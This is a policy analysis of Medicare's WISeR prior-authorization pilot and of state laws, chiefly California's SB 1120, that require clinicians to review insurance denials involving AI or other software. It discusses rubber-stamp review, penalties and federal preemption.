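CMS announced WISeR in June 2025 and started it six months later. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for the program in Ohio, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. The company said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, and that this was "the only path available" because CMS would not delay the start, according to EFF.

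Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March 2026. The companies were supposed to make a first decision within three days.

| Company and state | What CMS wrote | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
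| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its "denial patterns" raised questions | None released |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline | None released |

CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and warned that it would withhold payments if the company missed more deadlines. The agency was evidently monitoring the companies closely, at least after doctors began to complain.

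In a March survey about Innovaccer, one doctor said that three patients had cried at the bedside while they waited for approval to treat painful spinal fractures, and another had waited more than six weeks for a reply. People with complaints are more likely to answer such a survey, but other evidence also points to long delays. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. One request in CMS's records went unanswered for 83 days.

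There is less evidence on whether the refusals were right. According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. In Texas, the companies approved 62% of requests in their first decisions. The figure later rose to 84%, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage nationally. Those approval rates come from a Washington Post analysis cited in EFF's lawsuit and summarized by AASM, a professional association for sleep medicine.

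The comparison with Medicare Advantage exaggerates the problem, because CMS chose services for WISeR that it suspected of being wasteful. The increase in approvals from 62% to 84% is more worrying, because it means that more than half of the requests first refused in Texas were later approved. AASM attributes the increase to human review, which is strange because a clinician is supposed to review every refusal before the company issues it. The 84% may include requests that doctors resubmitted with more documents. If it doesn't, the company may have issued the first refusals without the required review.

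None of this shows how long the clinicians spent on each request or how the software influenced them. Slow answers are not evidence of careful review, since most of the delay may have come from queues and broken portals. EFF notes that little is known about the companies' AI systems and is still waiting for more records. A report on CMS's first audit would help, and 31 House Democrats have asked the agency when it will share the findings, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

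### CMS's defense and the exemption for reliable doctors

According to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, CMS says that licensed clinicians make all decisions not to pay and that the pilot doesn't change what Medicare covers. Federal officials told KFF Health News that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, but the doctors and patients it interviewed described the pilot as "horrendous" and full of red tape (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

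CMS's statement about clinicians could be accurate even if their review is nominal. Cigna and UnitedHealth also say that doctors make their denials.

The agency has tried to reduce the burden on doctors with good records. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) reported that the agency planned to exempt doctors in Washington state with at least 10 requests and a 90% approval rate from July 6, and then to extend the exemption to the other five states. If a doctor made ten requests and each had a 62% chance of approval, the rate for first requests in Texas, the doctor would have only about a 6% chance of qualifying. If each had an 84% chance, the doctor's chance of qualifying would be about 51%. Doctors who know the rules well should do better than this, but wrong refusals could keep some of them from qualifying.

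### Congress and the future of the pilot

Both Democrats and Republicans have criticized WISeR. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress before it took effect. The GAO found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies.

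In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). But on July 16 the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up Democratic Senator Ron Wyden's resolution to repeal the pilot. The House bill then stalled.

Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, points out that CMS announced WISeR within days of celebrating a promise by major private insurers to require prior authorization less often. The agency has also considered adding more urgent care to the pilot, and a June 2025 planning document lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. CMS had chosen the first services partly because a delay was unlikely to harm patients, which would be much harder to say of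 cancer treatment.

WISeR was still running in November 2026 under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11. Hanson reports that opponents could use the next spending bill to stop the pilot before Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on January 3, 2027.

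## State laws that require a clinician to decide

States regulate the health insurance policies that people buy for themselves or that employers buy from an insurer, which Medicare's rules don't cover. California has long allowed only a clinician to deny care under these policies as medically unnecessary. In 2024 it added rules for software through SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. At least ten other states have since passed laws on the same subject. Most require a clinician to make or approve a denial, and a few specify what the clinician must consider, but none appears to set a minimum time for the review.

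### California's SB 1120, clause by clause

SB 1120 covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that a health plan or its contractor uses to review medical necessity, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024). Because this includes algorithms and other software, it matters little whether PxDx counts as AI. The law amends section 1367.01 of the Health and Safety Code, which applies to health plans, and makes matching changes to the Insurance Code.

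| Clause of section 1367.01 | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (k)(1)(A) | The tool uses the patient's clinical history, circumstances and other records, "as applicable" | Which records apply to a particular claim |
| (k)(1)(B) | The tool does not rely solely on group data | How much weight group data can have |
| (k)(1)(D) | The tool does not "supplant" clinicians' decisions | What counts as supplanting |
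| (k)(1)(G) | State regulators can inspect the tool | Whether they can also see how long reviewers spent |
| (k)(1)(H) | The plan's written policies disclose how it uses and oversees the tool | How detailed the disclosure must be |
| (k)(1)(I) | The plan periodically reviews the tool's performance and results | How often |
| (k)(2) | The tool does not deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds, and a clinician decides after reviewing the patient's case | How closely the clinician must look |
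| (h)(6) | Regulators may impose a penalty for each failure | The amount |

Other clauses forbid discrimination and misuse of patient data. One requires that the tool not harm the patient "directly or indirectly". Taken literally, this clause would make a plan liable for any harmful mistake the software contributed to.

A system like PxDx, which compares two codes, may not satisfy the requirement to use a patient's clinical history. An insurer could argue that the history isn't "applicable" to a code check. nH Predict bases its estimates on past patients, but it also uses the individual's diagnosis, age and abilities, so it probably doesn't rely "solely" on group data.

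### A doctor who only clicks

The older rule, section 1367.01(e), specifies who may deny care but not what that person has to do. Cigna could therefore argue that its doctors' approval of PxDx denials was enough, though Judge Drozd rejected that argument on the facts alleged. The rule also refers to "requests for authorization", so an insurer might argue that it doesn't apply to bills for care already given. SB 1120 expressly covers reviews before, during and after care.

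SB 1120 requires the clinician to decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A regulator can therefore establish a violation by showing that the doctor never reviewed the history when it was relevant, without having to prove whether the doctor or the software made the decision. The requirement also seems to rule out leaving the records entirely to a nurse, as Jay Ken Iinuma testified that he did at Aetna, unless the nurse's summary counts as the history.

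Legislators strengthened this passage late in the process by adding the word "reviewing" and the direct ban on denials by software. The draft set out in July 2024 in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) contained neither.

The final wording is ambiguous. It allows only a clinician to make "a determination of medical necessity", which, taken literally, includes approvals and would stop plans from approving care automatically. Legislators probably did not intend this, since another clause lets other plan staff approve requests.

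SB 1120 mainly addresses the reviewer's access to information. It sets no minimum review time and does not protect a doctor whose employer objects to slow work or frequent disagreement with the software. It also doesn't require plans to record which documents the doctor opened, so an inspector may have only a signature and a file to examine.

An existing clause could help by requiring a plan that denies care to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. One Cigna medical director reportedly signed 121,000 PxDx denials in two months. If 1% of them had each led to a ten-minute call, the calls would have taken about 200 hours, five times as long as signing all 121,000 at the average speed.

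The penalties could matter for bulk denials because they apply to each failure. A willful violation by a health plan is also a crime, according to the bill's official digest (California Legislature, 2025). But the section sets no amount for the administrative penalties. In 2014, Cigna expected to save about $135 for each nerve test it denied through PxDx. If regulators caught one unlawful denial in ten, the penalty for each one caught would have to exceed $1,350 to make the denials unprofitable.

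### How other states' laws differ

The table sorts the main requirements by what they demand of an insurer. A state can appear in several rows.

| Requirement | States | Effect on a doctor who signs without reading |
|---|---|---|
| Software may not make the denial | California, Maryland, Texas | Unclear, because the doctor formally makes it |
| A clinician makes, approves or takes part in the denial | Arizona, California, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Nebraska, Washington | Little, if a signature is enough |
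| The clinician reviews the patient's history and circumstances | California, Washington | Forbids it |
| The reviewer uses independent medical judgment | Arizona, Utah | Probably forbids it |
| The insurer discloses its use of AI | Alabama, California, Colorado, Nebraska, Utah | None directly |
| Regulators can inspect or audit the software | California, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas, Washington | Could expose it, if the system records reviewers' work |
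| The insurer reports on denials that involved AI | Maryland, Washington | Could show regulators where to look |

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) is a few sentences long and does not mention AI. It requires a medical director to "individually review" each medical-necessity denial, whether before or after care. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations "from any other source". That includes a nurse's recommendation, so the law would apply to both PxDx and the "click and close" habit that former Cigna doctors described. The law does not specify what the director has to read.

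Arizona previously required the medical director to sign the written denial, according to a summary from the Arizona Legislature (2025). In September 2025 the state dropped the physical signature for prior authorization denials, but ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* reports that insurers must still record which medical director was responsible. The new law, in force since the end of June 2026, requires considerably more than a signature.

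An earlier version of Arizona's bill would have banned the use of AI to deny care on medical grounds and made it "unprofessional conduct" for a clinician to issue a denial without individual review. The second provision would have given doctors a personal reason to resist productivity targets, because professional misconduct can endanger a license. The final law includes neither provision.

Texas also narrowed its bill. An early version of *S.B. No. 815* barred insurers' reviewers from using software to "suggest" or "recommend" a denial, or to assist in making one. The final law bans using software "to make, wholly or partly" an adverse determination, with an exception for administrative support and fraud detection. It is unclear whether software partly makes a denial when it flags a claim and a doctor signs the denial. If it does, Texas has banned systems like PxDx from medical-necessity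 denials, but otherwise the law may change little.

Several other states only forbid insurers from using AI as the "sole" basis for a denial. An insurer can comply by adding a human reviewer or another reason, as it can with the word "alone" in CMS's memo on predictions. Iowa's law expressly lets AI do the initial review of a request, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Georgia's law requires a clinical peer to take part before an AI system can issue a denial, and the system may not override the peer's judgment.

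Utah's law, due to take effect in January 2027, uses nearly the same language as Arizona's. Washington's law took effect in June 2026 and lists the same three things for the clinician to review as California's does. It also requires the insurer to disclose the reviewing clinician's credentials and specialties when it denies a request.

Washington insurers must report each year the percentage of their prior authorization denials that AI "aided". The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) requires quarterly reports that include whether software was used in making adverse decisions. These figures will show how common such tools are, but they won't distinguish a careful review from a two-second one. A second Maryland law lets the insurance commissioner investigate significant increases in denials, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Senate staff recommended something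 similar for Medicare Advantage.

Colorado may produce more useful evidence because the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), due to take effect in January 2027, requires AI systems to keep audit logs and insurers to describe their human oversight to regulators. Its opening declaration warns against denials "without meaningful human oversight", but the binding part requires only "human review and approval" by a qualified professional. The law doesn't require the logs to show how long the reviewer spent or which documents they opened.

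Illinois and Indiana passed laws in 2026 on downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Illinois will require a person to make or review every downcoding decision from 2028, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). Reviewers could rubber-stamp these decisions too, since they can approve a lower payment as quickly as a denial.

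### Review time, caseloads and pay

The statutes in California, Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas and Colorado set no minimum review time and no limit on how many cases a reviewer can handle. Published summaries of the laws in Alabama, Georgia, Iowa, Utah and Washington don't mention either one. In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a human to sign off on AI decisions but doesn't specify how much review is enough. He also said that people tend to become lazy and accept what a computer suggests.

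A minimum review time would be easy to enforce but crude. One minute, for example, is more than a doctor needs to spot a duplicate request but too little to read a long hospital record. A doctor could also leave the file open and do something else. Requiring insurers to log review times and letting auditors question the shortest ones would probably work better.

Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) forbids companies that review care from being paid based on their "volume of denials" and from rewarding or penalizing reviewers on that basis. The rule on reviewers resembles the existing federal ban, but the limit on how insurers can pay contractors goes beyond it.

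The known incentives in these cases might still be legal under Nebraska's law. An insurer could argue that Cigna's productivity scores, naviHealth's length-of-stay target and EviCore's risk contracts don't depend on the volume of denials. However, denials do help naviHealth's staff meet their target and help EviCore earn more.

Nebraska's deadlines could encourage hasty denials. After receiving the necessary information, a reviewer has 72 hours to decide an urgent request and seven days to decide any other. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the request counts as approved. This protects patients from delay, but an insurer with too few doctors might prefer a quick denial to an automatic approval. The law partly offsets this risk by entitling the treating doctor to discuss a medical denial with the clinician responsible. A physician who decides an appeal must consider the relevant medical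 records, but the law doesn't explicitly require this for the first review.

### The regulators' survey and guidance

NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, surveyed 93 health insurers in 16 states and published the results in 2025 (Kansas Legislative Research Department, *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance*, 2026). According to KFF, 84% of the insurers used AI or machine learning for tasks that included prior authorization, other reviews of care and disease management.

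This shows that the technology is common, but the 84% could include insurers that use AI only to approve requests or find patients for a diabetes program. The figure doesn't measure how many denials involved AI or what the human reviewers did. It may also leave out fixed-rule systems if insurers didn't count them as AI when they answered, just as Cigna doesn't describe PxDx as AI.

NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023, and at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026. The bulletin, which covers all kinds of insurance, states that decisions made with AI must still comply with existing insurance law. It also calls for insurers to adopt written policies and controls against harmful outcomes. Regulators can ask how an insurer or its vendor built, tested and used a system. The bulletin could help an examiner get information about a tool like nH Predict, but other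 laws determine whether a clinician must review a denial.

It is unclear whether any state has penalized an insurer under SB 1120 or the newer laws. A lack of cases would not mean much, because several of these laws took effect only in 2026 or are not yet in effect. The older California rule has been in force longer, and its best-known use against automated denials is the patients' lawsuit over PxDx.

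### The plans states cannot reach

ERISA largely shields self-insured employer plans from state insurance law, and KFF expects it to block state AI laws on claims review for these plans too. The exception that saved the state-law claim in the PxDx case generally doesn't help their members. Two people with the same Cigna card could therefore have different rights if one's employer buys insurance from Cigna and the other's only hires Cigna to process claims.

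States have even less power over Medicare Advantage. The California committee cited the nH Predict lawsuit as one reason for SB 1120, but the law is unlikely to protect the patients in that case, because the judge has already held that federal Medicare standards displace their claims under state insurance statutes.

*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) reviews an article by the law professor Jennifer Oliva, who proposes avoiding these limits by regulating the software's maker. She wants states to treat coverage algorithms somewhat as the federal government treats high-risk medical devices. A specialized state office would have to validate an algorithm before a vendor could sell it, and would monitor it afterward. Patients could sue over violations. Oliva argues that ERISA would not override such a law because the law would regulate a product, much as states already regulate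 software that benefit plans use.

Oliva acknowledges that courts might disagree. If they did, according to Monahan, the law would still reach every other kind of coverage, including Medicare Advantage. That seems optimistic about Medicare Advantage, given how broadly judges have read Medicare's override of state law. The proposal would also do more to prevent bad software than to prevent nominal review. An approved algorithm would probably make fewer mistakes, but a doctor could still sign its recommendations without reading them. Because the duties fall on vendors, it is also less clear how they would apply to a system an insurer builds for itself, such as Cigna's PxDx.

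### Insurers' objections and the doctors' reply

Three insurance trade groups opposed California's SB 1120 unless it was amended. They wrote that plans had used automated tools for years, but never in isolation. They also wrote that the law already required a competent professional to review denials and gave patients access to independent medical review. They objected mainly that the bill would raise costs by requiring reviewers to have the same specialty as the treating doctor. The final law doesn't contain that requirement.

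Insurers also object to having different rules in each state. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News that dealing with differing state laws takes time away from getting patients the right care. AHIP, the largest of the trade groups involved, wants a "consistent, national approach". Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told a House committee in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial".

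If that is true across the industry, requiring a clinician to decide should be a small burden for insurers. Many of them promised in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials made on clinical grounds, according to KFF. The burden is heavier if the clinician has to read the patient's history each time, but that step is also the most likely to catch mistakes. Not every insurer has fought these laws. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska's *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act signed into law* credits a partnership with the state's hospital and medical associations for reaching consensus on the bill.

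The California Medical Association, which sponsored SB 1120, answered that AI tools can rely on faulty, outdated or biased data, so a physician needs the final say. The Arizona Medical Association introduced the bill in its state, according to its *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025). John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told KFF Health News that insurers already use AI and that doctors still face delays, opaque decisions and "crushing administrative work".

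Doctors also have a financial interest, because insurers' denials reduce their income. This may help explain why they want a doctor to approve every denial and have shown less interest in the unnecessary care that insurers approve, but it doesn't make their argument wrong.

### The federal effort to override state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what it called excessive state regulation of AI. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and proposed withholding some federal money from states that keep them, with exceptions for subjects such as protecting children. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told KFF Health News that a challenge to the order "would be very likely to succeed". Congress generally holds the power to override state law, and it has twice declined to stop states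 from regulating AI.

The administration then released a policy framework asking Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws but preserve states' power to enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. The framework doesn't mention insurance claims, and in May 2026 KFF called it an open question whether state protections would survive. Congress had not passed an override by then. It is unclear whether the Justice Department has challenged any of the health insurance laws.

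The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warned that states might retreat for fear of a legal fight. Some may have, but Becker's Payer Issues counted seven states that passed laws in 2026 on insurers' use of AI. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 state bills on AI in health care in the first half of the year, 29 of which became law.

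An override aimed at AI laws would probably not affect Arizona's statute, because it regulates how a medical director decides and applies to recommendations from any source. California's older clinician rule should be safe for the same reason. SB 1120 is more exposed because its requirement that the clinician review the patient's history, which does the most to prevent rubber-stamping, is in the same subdivision as its rules for software.
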